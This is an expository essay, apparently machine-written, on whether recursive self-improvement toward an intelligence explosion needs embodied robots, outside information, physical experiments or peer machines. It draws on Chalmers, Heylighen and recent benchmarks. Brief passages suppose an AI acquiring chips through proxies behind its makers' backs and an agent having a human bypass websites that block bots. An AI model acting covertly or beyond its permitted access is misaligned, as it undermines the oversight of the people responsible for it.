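# Whether an intelligence explosion needs robots that act on the physical world and study one another

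## What the argument says and what it would take to be true

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence to far above the human level. It would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs or improves its successor, making it more capable than itself. Some critics hold that software cannot do this alone. They think the machines would need bodies, or at least some physical means of changing the world, and a community of other machines to examine them.

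The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

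The argument relies heavily on its second step, which treats designing machines as a purely intellectual activity. Critics who say an intelligence explosion needs bodies or factories are mostly disputing that step. A design can't compute anything until someone builds it, and its designer often can't tell whether it is an improvement until someone tests it. Good wrote that memory and meaning need "embodiment" in such a machine, by which he meant a physical representation of them inside it, like the one in the brain. In the debate about robots, however, embodiment means having a body with sensors and moving parts, through which a system acts on the physical world.

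### Chalmers's version of the argument

In *The Singularity*, named after his term for the intelligence explosion, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated Good's reasoning so that an opponent would have to say which step fails. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. The equivalence premise is that AI will arrive before long, meaning within centuries. The extension premise is that AI+ will follow soon after AI, meaning within decades, and the amplification premise is that AI++ will follow equally soon after AI+.

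All three premises hold only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a shortage of resources would be a situational defeater, and a decision to stop would be a motivational one. Chalmers keeps the definition narrow because the conclusion would be close to trivial if a defeater were anything that stops an explosion.

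The amplification premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its maker, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers thinks such diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, though he expects modest gains in design ability to produce large gains in the systems designed.

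Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. It needs only a capacity that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it are better at creating systems with still more. His example is programming ability. Other abilities will then grow only to the extent that they correlate with programming ability, or with the ability to create systems that have them, and Chalmers treats the strength of that link as an open question. This matters for any claim about bodies, because a machine might lack much of human intelligence and still be able to start the process. In the work that the post *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* summarises, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky likewise holds that Good's ultraintelligent machine would be enough to start the process but is far more capable than it would need to be.

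### The six premises and who holds them

The argument that machines need robots and peers runs as follows.

1. Intelligence needs a body.
2. A closed system, one that receives no new information from outside while it improves itself, stops improving.
3. Finding improvements takes physical experiments.
4. Better machines need better hardware, which someone or something must physically build.
5. A machine cannot learn enough about itself by self-inspection, that is, by examining its own structure and workings.
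6. So machines must study one another, and these machines must be robots.

No published text seems to put all six together, so the argument is a reconstruction from authors who each hold part of it and might well reject the rest.

*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, an essay posted in 2011 on the internet forum LessWrong, comes closest to stating the full argument. It touches on the first five premises. It argues that general intelligence results largely from interaction between an agent and an environment that supplies tests and a constant stream of data. It also argues that self-improvement uses up resources, which a machine would have to get from the existing chip industry, and that nobody knows whether an intelligence at any given level can handle its own complexity. The essay contains nothing about machines that study one another. One of its examples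 is also out of date. The author asked why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from the rules alone, and a later commenter replied that one now had.

Other writers each hold one of the premises. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen holds a version of premise 1, as does Gordon Moore, a founder of the chip maker Intel. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a forum page of objections and replies, quotes Moore as saying that human development involved hands as well as intellect. The same page quotes Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer who writes on the brain, making a claim close to premise 2, that experience and training largely define intelligence and that both take time in each domain. Hawkins does not claim, though, that the experience has to come through a body.

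In support of premise 3, the futurist Anders Sandberg includes gathering information by experiment in a list of things that might slow an explosion. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore 2011) reproduces the list in order to rebut it. *The Industrial Explosion*, by the research group Forethought, accepts part of this point, saying that some kinds of technological progress may have to wait for more physical infrastructure on which to run experiments. Hawkins also offers a version of premise 4, since he expects limits on the size and speed of computers to end any acceleration.

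Premise 5 has support from both a critic and a defender of the intelligence explosion, but they require different amounts of self-understanding. Chalmers reports in *The Singularity: A Reply* that the critic, AI researcher Igor Aleksander, holds that designing a system of greater than human intelligence requires complete self-knowledge. Loosemore, the defender, names one absolute prerequisite for an explosion, an AI smart enough to understand its own design. Complete self-knowledge may be beyond any system, while an engineer's working knowledge of a design is much less demanding. Whether premise 5 is true depends on which of these "enough" means.

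The two halves of the last premise come from different sources. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding argues that new machines come from a large system of people and tools, not from ingenuity alone. This supports the need for a community, but not for a community of robots. The need for robots comes from Aberystwyth University's *Why AI can't ever reach its full potential without a physical body* (2020), which argues that agents understand each other's actions through shared bodily experience, so AI with social abilities will need robots. Its subject is conversation and the sense of self. Neither work claims that robots have to study one another before machines can improve.

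### What each premise would support alone

Any one of the first five premises could be true while the other four are false, although some support each other. For instance, if improvements depend on physical experiments, that is a reason to expect a closed system to stall. But it could also stall because it lacked new text or problems, which people could send it over a network.

| Premise, if true alone | What an explosion would need | Would it need robots? |
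|---|---|---|
| 1. Intelligence needs a body | A body for at least one machine, at some stage of its learning | Yes, but one might do |
| 2. A closed system stops improving | New information from outside | No; users, instruments or records could supply it |
| 3. Improvements take physical experiments | Laboratories and someone to run them | Not if people do the work |
| 4. Better machines need better hardware | Chip factories, materials and power | Not if existing industry does the building |
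| 5. Self-inspection is not enough | An outside examiner, or a method of improvement that needs little self-knowledge | No; the examiner could be a person or a program |

Premise 6 is a conclusion that does not follow from the other five premises alone. To get from premise 5 to peer study, the examination of one machine by another of the same kind, a critic has to add that improvement depends on the missing knowledge and that nothing else can supply it, including human researchers, measuring tools and programs of a different kind. To get from peer study to robots, the critic also has to add either that only a machine with a body is a competent examiner, which premise 1 might support, or that the examination is itself a physical task that nobody can do on the machine's behalf. This derivation does not use premises 2 and 4, which could both be true even if no machine ever studied another.

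The premises also challenge different parts of Chalmers's argument. Premise 1 challenges the equivalence premise only for AI without a body, and Chalmers replies that builders can give an AI a body if it needs one. Premises 2 and 5 challenge the proportionality thesis, since greater intelligence would not help a machine once it ran out of information or self-knowledge. Premises 3 and 4 look more like situational defeaters. Chalmers admits that the line is blurry, because a lack of resources may stop a machine from using its capacity to build a better one, or may mean that it never had the capacity. A critic whose objection rests on chip factories could therefore accept Chalmers's conclusion, which holds only "absent defeaters", and still expect no explosion. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature eventually run out of resources such as energy, though he thinks foreseeable energy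 supplies would last for many generations of AI+.

### Three meanings of "requires", and whose hands do the work

The strongest version of the claim that an explosion requires robots is that none is possible without them, whatever the time and money available. A weaker version is that an explosion without them is possible in principle but not feasible in practice. The 2011 essay makes this kind of claim about learning without an environment, which it considers theoretically possible for a machine with unlimited computing resources. The weakest version is that an explosion without robots would only be slower.

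The last two can differ only in degree, as some arithmetic shows. Chalmers imagines machines that need two years of work, by their own clock, to produce successors twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first generation takes two calendar years, the next one year, the next six months, and the whole series fits into four years. The example already assumes that someone makes the faster processors. If each generation also needs a physical step that does not speed up, and that step takes six months, the 49 generations needed for a hundredfold gain in intelligence will take about 28 years. If the step takes five years, they will take about 249.

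Intelligence keeps growing in both cases. Chalmers's "within decades" would include the first and exclude the second, whereas Loosemore counts even a century-long rise to a thousand times the human level as an explosion of sorts. So a critic who holds premise 3 or 4 has to say how long the physical step takes and how many generations have to wait for it. If machines can make several rounds of improvement on the same chips, only some generations are delayed.

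It also matters who or what does the physical work. A machine could use its own body, or it could rely on delegated physical action, which is work that people or equipment outside the AI system do at its direction. In the 2011 essay, for example, an AI buys shares in chip manufacturers to get more and better processors made. In Chalmers's reply to an objection about the limits of computation, an AI produces a series of outputs that lead, through physical processes outside it, to the assembly of a new kind of machine.

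The essay argues that delegation would be slow because people would ask questions and become suspicious. That is a fair worry if the machine acts behind its makers' backs, but much less so if they want a better machine and are glad to order the chips themselves. Delegation would still take time, since people work at human speed and factories have to be built, but this does not show that the AI needs a body of its own.

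### A test case: an AI system in a data centre

One imaginary system can serve as a test for all six premises. It runs in a data centre and has no robot, but it can read and edit copies of its own weights and run experiments on those copies.

Many current AI systems are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. The weights are the numbers in those calculations, often many billions of them, that determine how the network responds. Training sets the weights. A program repeatedly gives the network examples or tasks, measures how far its output falls short, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the shortfall. Compute is the computing power available for training, running and testing AI systems.

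The system in the test case might copy its weights, train the copy by a new method, and give the original and the copy the same problems. If the copy does better, it becomes the starting point for the next round. No step in this cycle requires a robot. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* notes that researchers can test entirely within a computer whether an automated AI researcher has improved, whereas testing better algorithms for robots requires expensive feedback from the real world. The test case therefore favors the view that software is enough, because AI research is the one kind of research whose subject is already on the lab's computers. Chalmers's question about linked abilities, here whether gains in AI research would carry over to medicine or engineering, remains open.

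Everyone in the debate accepts that the system depends on a physical data centre, with a power supply and people who repair it. They disagree about what else it needs. In the strict form of the case, the system receives no new information from outside, its stock of chips stays fixed, and nobody does physical work at its direction. That leaves only the software loop, in which AI improves algorithms and training methods on the chips it already has.

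Looser forms of the case first give the system an internet connection, then laboratory staff to carry out its experiments, then a supply of new chips, which opens the hardware loop from better chips to better AI. If improvement stalls in the strict form and resumes once the system is connected, that supports premise 2 but not premise 1. If it resumes only when new chips arrive, and ordinary factories made them, that supports premise 4, but robots have still played no part. The case also separates the two halves of premise 6, because the system can run many copies of itself at once, and one copy can examine another's weights without either having a body.

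## Whether intelligence needs a body

Heylighen made the fullest case for the first premise in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a reply to Chalmers's article on the singularity. He supports embodied cognition, the view in cognitive science that thinking depends on the body and its interactions with its surroundings as well as on the brain.

Heylighen argues that brains evolved to control action, because an animal has to find food and avoid predators. He therefore understands intelligence as continuous adaptation, in which an organism acts, senses what happened and corrects its course, through senses and muscles that carry a great deal of information. This contact with the world also gives the organism values, because some outcomes are good for it and others bad, and the organism uses those values to judge which facts are relevant. A system without such contact has neither values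 nor a sense of relevance, so he concludes that it will remain at best a "very sophisticated expert system", meaning a program that answers questions in one field by applying knowledge that human specialists have put into it.

The obvious counterexample in 2012 was Watson, the IBM computer that had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the year before. Watson had no body, yet it answered questions on almost any subject. Heylighen replied that it found its answers in a huge stock of text written by people with bodies, so it depended on their experience of the world and had none of its own.

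The same reply applies to today's language models, which learn from far more text than Watson held. But it can also count against premise 1. If a machine can get the benefit of a body from text written by people who have one, existing text may be all it needs. Heylighen's separate argument that a closed system settles at a fixed point is about new information from any source. He also does not think robots are the answer, because he expects superhuman intelligence to come from a "Global Brain", a network of people and machines.

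### What Chalmers's reply concedes

Chalmers answers that if a body and a culture are crucial to intelligence, the builders of AI can supply both. They could put the AI in a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems, and his three premises would still apply. Or they could simulate the body and the culture. He supports the equivalence premise mainly by arguing that a computer could copy the workings of a brain closely enough to behave as the brain does. He extends this argument to a brain together with its physical and cultural environment, which he says would take more computing resources to simulate but raise no new difficulty in principle.

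Chalmers thinks it more than likely that scientists will be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He adds a second century for whatever else in the brain matters to intelligence, and a third for embodiment and interaction with an environment. He calls these figures "seat-of-the-pants estimates". They fit his claim that AI will arrive within centuries, but they don't support a prediction that it will arrive within a decade.

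Chalmers answers Heylighen's argument about values in the same way. Heylighen suggested that a lack of values, like a shortage of resources, might slow an explosion until it levelled off. Chalmers points out that Heylighen's only stated reason is that values need a rich environment, so an AI in a rich environment would avoid the problem.

This reply is a good defence of an intelligence explosion, but not of one by software without a body. If the builders have to make robots, Heylighen is right about bodies, though wrong about explosions. Someone who thinks a data centre is enough can use only the second half of the reply, about simulated bodies, because those are software.

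Real bodies could also slow an intelligence explosion if every generation of machines had to spend years learning in one. The delay would mostly disappear if each new machine could inherit what an earlier one had learned. Neural networks allow this, since a copy of the weights includes whatever training put into them. One robot's training might then serve all its successors, wherever they ran.

### Grounding without a body

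Heylighen treats having a body and being in touch with the world as much the same thing, but Ma and Narayanan (2026) separate them in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They define embodiment as presence in physical space, and grounding as the link between a system's symbols and the things outside the system that those symbols stand for. For instance, a file's name is grounded for a program that can open the file and that gets an error when no such file exists, and the program needs no body to do either.

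Drawing on five published definitions of intelligence, they count an agent as intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience. In their view, prediction doesn't need grounding, because language models predict text from its statistical patterns alone. Motivation does, because an agent has to rank some states of affairs above others, and symbols alone don't provide a ranking. People can supply one by rating a model's answers. To understand causes, an agent has to act and see what changes. To learn from experience, it has to combine such rankings with trial and error. Programs have already done this in chess and Go, reaching superhuman strength without bodies.

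Ma and Narayanan also respond to the argument from biology. They say animals needed intelligence because survival is a hard and lengthy goal in a complicated, changing environment, but that a sufficiently complex goal in a sufficiently complex digital environment could require intelligence too.

Their conclusion follows almost directly from their definition, and they admit that other definitions could lead to different conclusions. Heylighen could reply that a machine that relies on rankings from human raters still lacks values in his sense, since nothing is good or bad for the machine itself. This matters only if intelligence requires goals of one's own rather than just skill in reaching goals.

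Ma and Narayanan reject the claim that intelligence without a body is impossible, but they concede that it may not be feasible. One objection to digital environments is that they carry too little information to stand in for the real world. Ma and Narayanan reply that this is a practical limit, since a computer can represent a continuous signal without loss if it samples the signal often enough. Still, they expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems, because a rich and consistent simulated world is hard to build. They say a system could in theory learn how objects behave from images and sound, but that a body may be the only workable way to learn this.

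### Two stricter ideas of embodiment

Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) argue in *Glamour muscles* that an ordinary robot isn't embodied in any sense that matters. Like an image classifier, it turns inputs into outputs by rules that its designers fixed. Moving gives it some control over its inputs, which may help it learn faster, but they see no reason to think that moving through space is uniquely informative. They think a program without a body could learn the same causes and effects from a large enough set of data. Here they go further than Ma and Narayanan, who hold that an agent has to interact with an environment to understand causes.

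Beaulieu and Kriegman describe embodiment as the continual negotiation of a body's own function, design and integrity. A living thing grows and repairs the parts with which it senses and acts, and it dies if it fails to do so. A phone, by contrast, can flash a warning when its battery runs low, but if the battery runs out, the phone works as well as ever once someone plugs it in.

As an example of a machine that comes closer, they describe an experiment by the cyberneticist Gordon Pask. He grew metal circuits by electrochemical deposition, in which a current makes metal build up from a solution. Competing automata controlled the growth at different points, and Pask gave energy only to those whose circuits were becoming sensitive to sound. The circuits developed that sensitivity although nobody had designed a part to detect sound.

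Beaulieu and Kriegman say that, under this definition, a program unable to move might be more embodied than a walking, talking robot. The system in the data centre takes part in its own design by editing copies of its own weights, but it would probably still fall short of their standard. They argue that when programmers let an algorithm change some of its own constraints, the limits on what it may change stay fixed. Also, nothing in the test case puts the system's survival at stake. If intelligence did need this kind of embodiment, putting the system in a robot would not provide it.

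In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) goes further and denies that algorithms act at all, even when they control robots. He argues that organisms are autopoietic, meaning they continually make their own parts, and so they have a goal of their own, to stay alive, while an algorithm's goals always come from outside. He also argues that organisms are embodied in a special sense, because they have no division between software and hardware. A cell's genes code for the enzymes that read them, whereas engineers keep software and hardware separate so that one computer can run many programs.

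Jaeger's third reason is that organisms live in what he calls a large world, where information is scarce and misleading and most problems have no clear definition, while algorithms exist in a small world of explicit, well-defined data. He lists seven marks of general intelligence and thinks algorithms can manage only reasoning, problem solving and some forms of learning. In his view, they can't use common sense, set their own goals, deal with ambiguity or create new representations of what they know. If artificial general intelligence ever comes, he expects it to come from a biological laboratory.

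Jaeger's argument therefore gives little support to the claim that machines need robots, since on his view robots wouldn't help. It also doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. Chalmers's argument requires only a capacity that amplifies itself, and a program might have one while working entirely toward goals that people had set. Jaeger grants that algorithms may outdo people at particular tasks. If designing AI systems is one of those tasks, improvement could begin without anything that he would call an agent.

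### Four cases

Four cases, some real and some imaginary, help to show which part of having a body might matter.

| Case | Body | Grounded symbols | Feedback from its own actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a vat with memories | Lost | Yes, from its past | No |
| Agent in a simulated world | Simulated | Yes, to things in the simulation | Yes |
| Text-trained model with internet access | None | Disputed for text alone; yes once it uses tools | Yes |
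| Robot with a simple controller | Yes | Few or no symbols to ground | Yes |

The brain in the vat once belonged to a person, and surgeons now keep it alive without any input or output. If it still works, it can presumably do arithmetic or plan a novel. Thought therefore doesn't require having a body now, although it may require having had one. But the brain can't find out whether its new ideas are right, and Heylighen, who identifies intelligence with continuous adaptation, would say that its intelligence has stopped. Premise 1 therefore needs to be split into two claims, one about how intelligence forms and one about how it continues. A machine could satisfy the first by copying its weights from a robot.

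An agent in a simulated world has a software body of a sort, and it learns by moving it. If this is enough, premise 1 doesn't rule out an explosion inside a data centre. A critic who says it isn't enough needs to explain what is missing. The obvious candidate is detail, because a simulation contains only what its makers put in, directly or through data. This is a reason to doubt particular simulations, and it weakens as they improve.

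In the third case, Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that browses the internet, keeps files as a memory, writes its own tools and has to earn a certain sum of money by a deadline. It sells code fixes and small programs, tracks which work pays best and does more of it. A cooperative human transfers the money and gets past websites that block bots, but only on the agent's instructions. Ma and Narayanan claim that such an agent, "if implemented optimally", could handle tasks as complex as the human could, but that qualification assumes much of what they set out to show. Still, the example shows that an agent can get feedback from customers and error messages as well as from limbs, although this agent relies on a human's body in place of its own.

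A robot vacuum cleaner that turns whenever it hits a wall has sensors, motors and unbroken contact with the physical world, but nobody would call it intelligent. Ma and Narayanan write that embodiment is sufficient for intelligence, though not necessary. The vacuum cleaner shows that it isn't sufficient, at least by their definition of embodiment, because it has none of the understanding of causes that their definition of intelligence requires. A machine also needs to be able to learn from whatever experience its body may provide.

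### Unfamiliar games as a test

Heylighen's claim that a system without a body would not adapt to new situations was hard to test when he wrote. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, now gives a partial test. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. Each game involves a limited version of the cycle that Heylighen thought essential, in which the player acts, observes the result and corrects its course. Remembering text helps little because the rules are new.

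When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark launched in March 2026, every leading AI model scored below 1%, and the best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better in September, but its score depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what it can remember between moves (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

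ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. The model carries forward only the notes it writes, and Astra's best score was 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, the software condensed long histories, and the best score rose to 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with this harness, 34 points above its best score with the Standard one.

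Many reports compare the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW notes that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a large gain. Sol's scores also depended heavily on memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, and puts the average human tester at about 48%.

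The difference between the two harnesses bears directly on premise 1. Astra had no body in either one, and its score rose because software gave it a better memory of its own earlier thinking. At least some of its apparent inability to adapt was therefore due to forgetting that thinking.

Astra also learned from little experience. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions taken by those who finished each level. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the median on 96.0% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage on this measure. If a lifetime in a body teaches people how to explore an unfamiliar situation, that advantage should have appeared in the number of actions they used.

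Astra seems to have created new representations, one of the things Jaeger said algorithms can't do. As it played, it made up a compact algebraic shorthand for its notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. Jaeger could answer that each game is still a small world.

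That answer has some force. ARC Prize says that the games have fixed, closed-ended rules and goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence. The games also wait for the player to move, unlike predators and falling objects. Higher scores since then don't remove these limits. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with the provider's adapter, and 72.56% for the winner of a separate competition on the games, whose system can run offline.

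### Where physical tasks still defeat them

Models that do well at abstract games can still do badly at controlling a robot. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a simulated humanoid test that the testing company Artificial Analysis released on 25 November 2026. Nine language models wrote code to direct a virtual robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head, while a separate program kept it balanced. Each model practised each of ten household and industrial tasks five times before it was tested with changed rooms and lighting.

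All nine models earned full marks for navigating a warehouse. None put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they put a total of five dishes in the rack. Grasping was the persistent problem. Whenever a model did get a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed it between its palms without closing its fingers. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. In a separate trial, the models had information that a dish was fragile, but seven of them, including Astra, broke it at least once.

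A supporter of Heylighen could say he would have expected this, since text contains little of what people learn about plates by handling them. But some of the trouble comes from how the model is connected to the robot. Laurente-Ticong also describes a Robocurve experiment in which real robot arms had to stand three bottles upright. New control software let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. With no change to the model, its successes rose from five in ten attempts to ten in ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Systems made for robots can also do much better at a narrow job. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives a 96% success rate for Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 at sorting parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines.

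The failures support a modest version of premise 1, that skill with objects requires practice with objects, real or simulated. Ma and Narayanan concede something close to this about physical intuition. The need for practice, like the dexterity of robot hands, matters much more for whether AI systems could run a laboratory or build a factory by themselves than for whether they could write a better training program, which doesn't involve handling objects.

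### How Heylighen's prediction has fared

Part of the prediction has failed. An expert system applies knowledge that people have put into it, but Astra worked out the rules and goals of games that nobody had explained to it. To do that, it had to pick out the relevant features of each game, so a system without a body can have at least that much sense of relevance. Astra did this in small, orderly worlds, but Heylighen's limit included no exception for such worlds.

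His claim about values remains untested. Astra worked out what counted as winning each game, but it tried to win because of its training and the people who set it to play. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system finds and reaches a goal. It does not test whether a system without a body would form lasting goals of its own.

No one has tested the claim behind Heylighen's remark about Watson, that a machine gets its intelligence second-hand from people with bodies. A proper test would need a general-purpose system that had learned from neither a body nor any human text, pictures or recordings. Programs that learned Go by playing against themselves partly meet this condition, but people gave them the rules and the scoring, and they could only play Go. Until someone builds such a general system, Heylighen can credit any success of a language model to the people who wrote its training text. Whether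 he is right may not matter much for an intelligence explosion, though, because machines already have that text.

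## Whether a system cut off from the world stops improving

Heylighen's second argument against an intelligence explosion is about information rather than bodies. He argues that when a process keeps taking its own output as its next input, the results tend to settle at a fixed point, a value that the process leaves unchanged. His simplest example is taking square roots repeatedly. Starting from 100, this gives 10, 3.16, 1.78 and 1.33, and the numbers keep falling towards 1, which is its own square root.

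Heylighen's other example is a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor. A good compiler makes programs run faster, and since it is itself a program, it can also speed itself up. Heylighen supposes that the first pass doubles its speed, the second multiplies it by 1.3 and the third by only 1.1, so that the compiler ends up 2.86 times as fast as the original. If the gains keep shrinking at about that rate, its speed will level off at roughly three times the original.

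Heylighen cites evidence from artificial life, computer simulations in which digital organisms reproduce, vary and compete. These simulations produce new forms for a while and then stall. He thinks a system needs new information from outside to keep improving.

### How quickly the gains shrink

A simple test decides whether shrinking gains add up to a limit. Suppose that round n of self-improvement multiplies a system's capability by 1 + g(n), where g(n) is zero or more. After N rounds, capability has grown by a factor of

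(1 + g(1)) × (1 + g(2)) × … × (1 + g(N)).

Multiplying out the brackets shows that this product is at least 1 plus the sum of the gains. It is at most e (about 2.72) raised to the power of that sum, because 1 + g never exceeds e to the power g. So capability stays bounded if the gains add up to a finite total, and grows without limit if they don't.

If g(n) = 1/2^n, the gains are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on. They sum to 1, and capability never reaches 2.4 times its starting level. If g(n) = 1/n, the gains are 100%, 50%, 33% and so on. These also shrink towards zero, but their sum has no limit. After N rounds, capability is 2 × 3/2 × 4/3 × ... × (N + 1)/N = N + 1 times its starting level, so it reaches 100 times that level after 99 rounds. Heylighen's argument therefore holds only if the gains shrink fast enough.

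Growth without limit need not be explosive, though. In the 1/n case, the system gains the same absolute amount in every round, so if all rounds take equally long, its capability rises in a straight line. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers's argument on the grounds that a series of exponentially shrinking increases will reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions require each generation to exceed the last by at least some fixed amount, as happens in the 1/n case. This answers the formal objection, but Chalmers grants that a critic can still doubt that every generation will improve by that much.

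The square-root example can't settle that doubt, because it assumes the shrinking gains that Heylighen wants to prove. Repeated squaring also uses each output as the next input, but its gains grow. Starting from 2, it gives 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Squaring also has a fixed point at 1, but it moves any number above 1 further away. The question is whether self-improvement is more like taking roots or more like squaring.

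The compiler is a better example because there is a reason for its gains to shrink. A compiler speeds up a program without changing what the program does, so optimizing its own code makes it run faster but gives it no new ways to speed programs up. A machine that became better at designing machines would differ because its ability to make improvements would itself improve.

Even where a fixed point exists, it might be very high. Chalmers thinks it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to the limits of possible intelligence. He adds that even a machine near those limits might do in one second what took hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project five years. But this second point relies on much faster hardware, so it doesn't apply to a system confined to the chips it has.

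### The bootstrap fallacy

AI researchers had noticed programs stalling long before Heylighen wrote. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) explains that many researchers came to call the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". The programs they cited most were Douglas Lenat's AM, which looked for interesting mathematical concepts, and its successor Eurisko, which could also revise its own rules for searching. Both seemed to work well at first and then stopped making progress. Each discovery gave them more to combine, so the possibilities multiplied faster than the programs could search them.

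A more theoretical version of the objection is that no usable learner can be fully general. Any learner needs some bias, a built-in preference for certain kinds of explanation. A strong bias speeds up learning but limits what the learner can learn, while a weak one makes learning too slow for sizable problems.

Hall thinks this experience doesn't generalise to all possible machines. Evolution also searches and builds on what it finds, and by the same reasoning it should have stopped at single-celled life. The scientific community, which he considers the most compelling case, seems to have no limit to what it can learn, because some of its members will eventually try a bias that suits the problem.

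Evolution and science are good counterexamples to the bootstrap fallacy but poor ones to premise 2, because neither was cut off from the world. Organisms had to cope with a changing planet, and scientists take measurements. The stalled simulations may have lacked that kind of contact or a good search method, and researchers still consider the second explanation possible. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces current interest in open-endedness, the endless production of novelty, to artificial-life attempts to reproduce evolution in a computer.

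### What a machine can improve by itself

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, asks which parts of intelligence a machine could improve without outside help. He starts from a formula by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. But if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, perhaps because the easy discoveries come first, intelligence grows at a constant rate, as in the 1/n case.

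To find out which is more likely, Benthall considers prediction, which he regards as part of any kind of intelligence. He imagines an agent that gives each hypothesis a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule as data arrive. The agent could try to improve four things.

- Its accuracy in applying the rule, which can't get better than perfect.
- Its speed, which can't exceed what the hardware allows.
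- Its prior, which Benthall says no agent can improve intelligently, since the prior is by definition whatever the agent did not learn from data.
- Its data, which have no upper bound, but which it can collect only by interacting with the thing it wants to predict.

He concludes that the agent would soon need faster hardware and better data, and that changes to its algorithms alone would not produce an intelligence explosion. He also says the argument is not decisive.

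The argument's weakness is that knowing a limit exists is of little use unless we know how far away it is. Exact Bayesian updating is much too slow for most real problems, so a machine could improve a lot before it reached the limits on accuracy and speed. The claim about priors is true only by definition. Programmers often change a learning program's built-in assumptions and keep the changes that improve its predictions, and a machine could do the same with data it already had.

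The claim about data is much stronger, at least for predictions about the outside world. A sealed system can't work out who won last week's election, however long it thinks, but it could find out how a program behaves by running it.

Chalmers's exchange with the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord suggests something else that contact with the world might supply. Bringsjord argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine that computes what no ordinary computer can, so AI will never reach AI++. Chalmers replied first that AI++ may not need such a machine. If human brains do nothing that a computer couldn't do, then mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the class of systems that an ordinary computer could match, and there is no reason to think Einstein was near the top.

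Chalmers's second reply is that Bringsjord's theorem covers only what an AI can create from its internal resources and its digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no computer can reproduce, an AI able to observe and manipulate them might use them to build a new machine that it could not create through internal computation alone. Nobody knows whether such processes exist, and according to Chalmers's first reply, an intelligence explosion could happen without them.

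### Learning from the rules of a game

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, improved until it was stronger than any human player at games such as chess and Go, without any new information from outside. For each game, it started with the rules and a neural network with random weights, and it saw no human games. It played against itself, and training adjusted the network to predict the winner and to favour the moves that a search of possible continuations had found best.

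AlphaZero's only outside signal was the rules of the game, which were in place before it started. The rules determined who had won, so AlphaZero never had to rely on its own estimate of how well it was playing. It passed human strength at chess, though its gains had to level off eventually because chess has a best possible way to play. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that people designed the learning method and that it stayed fixed. AlphaZero therefore got better at games but not at improving itself.

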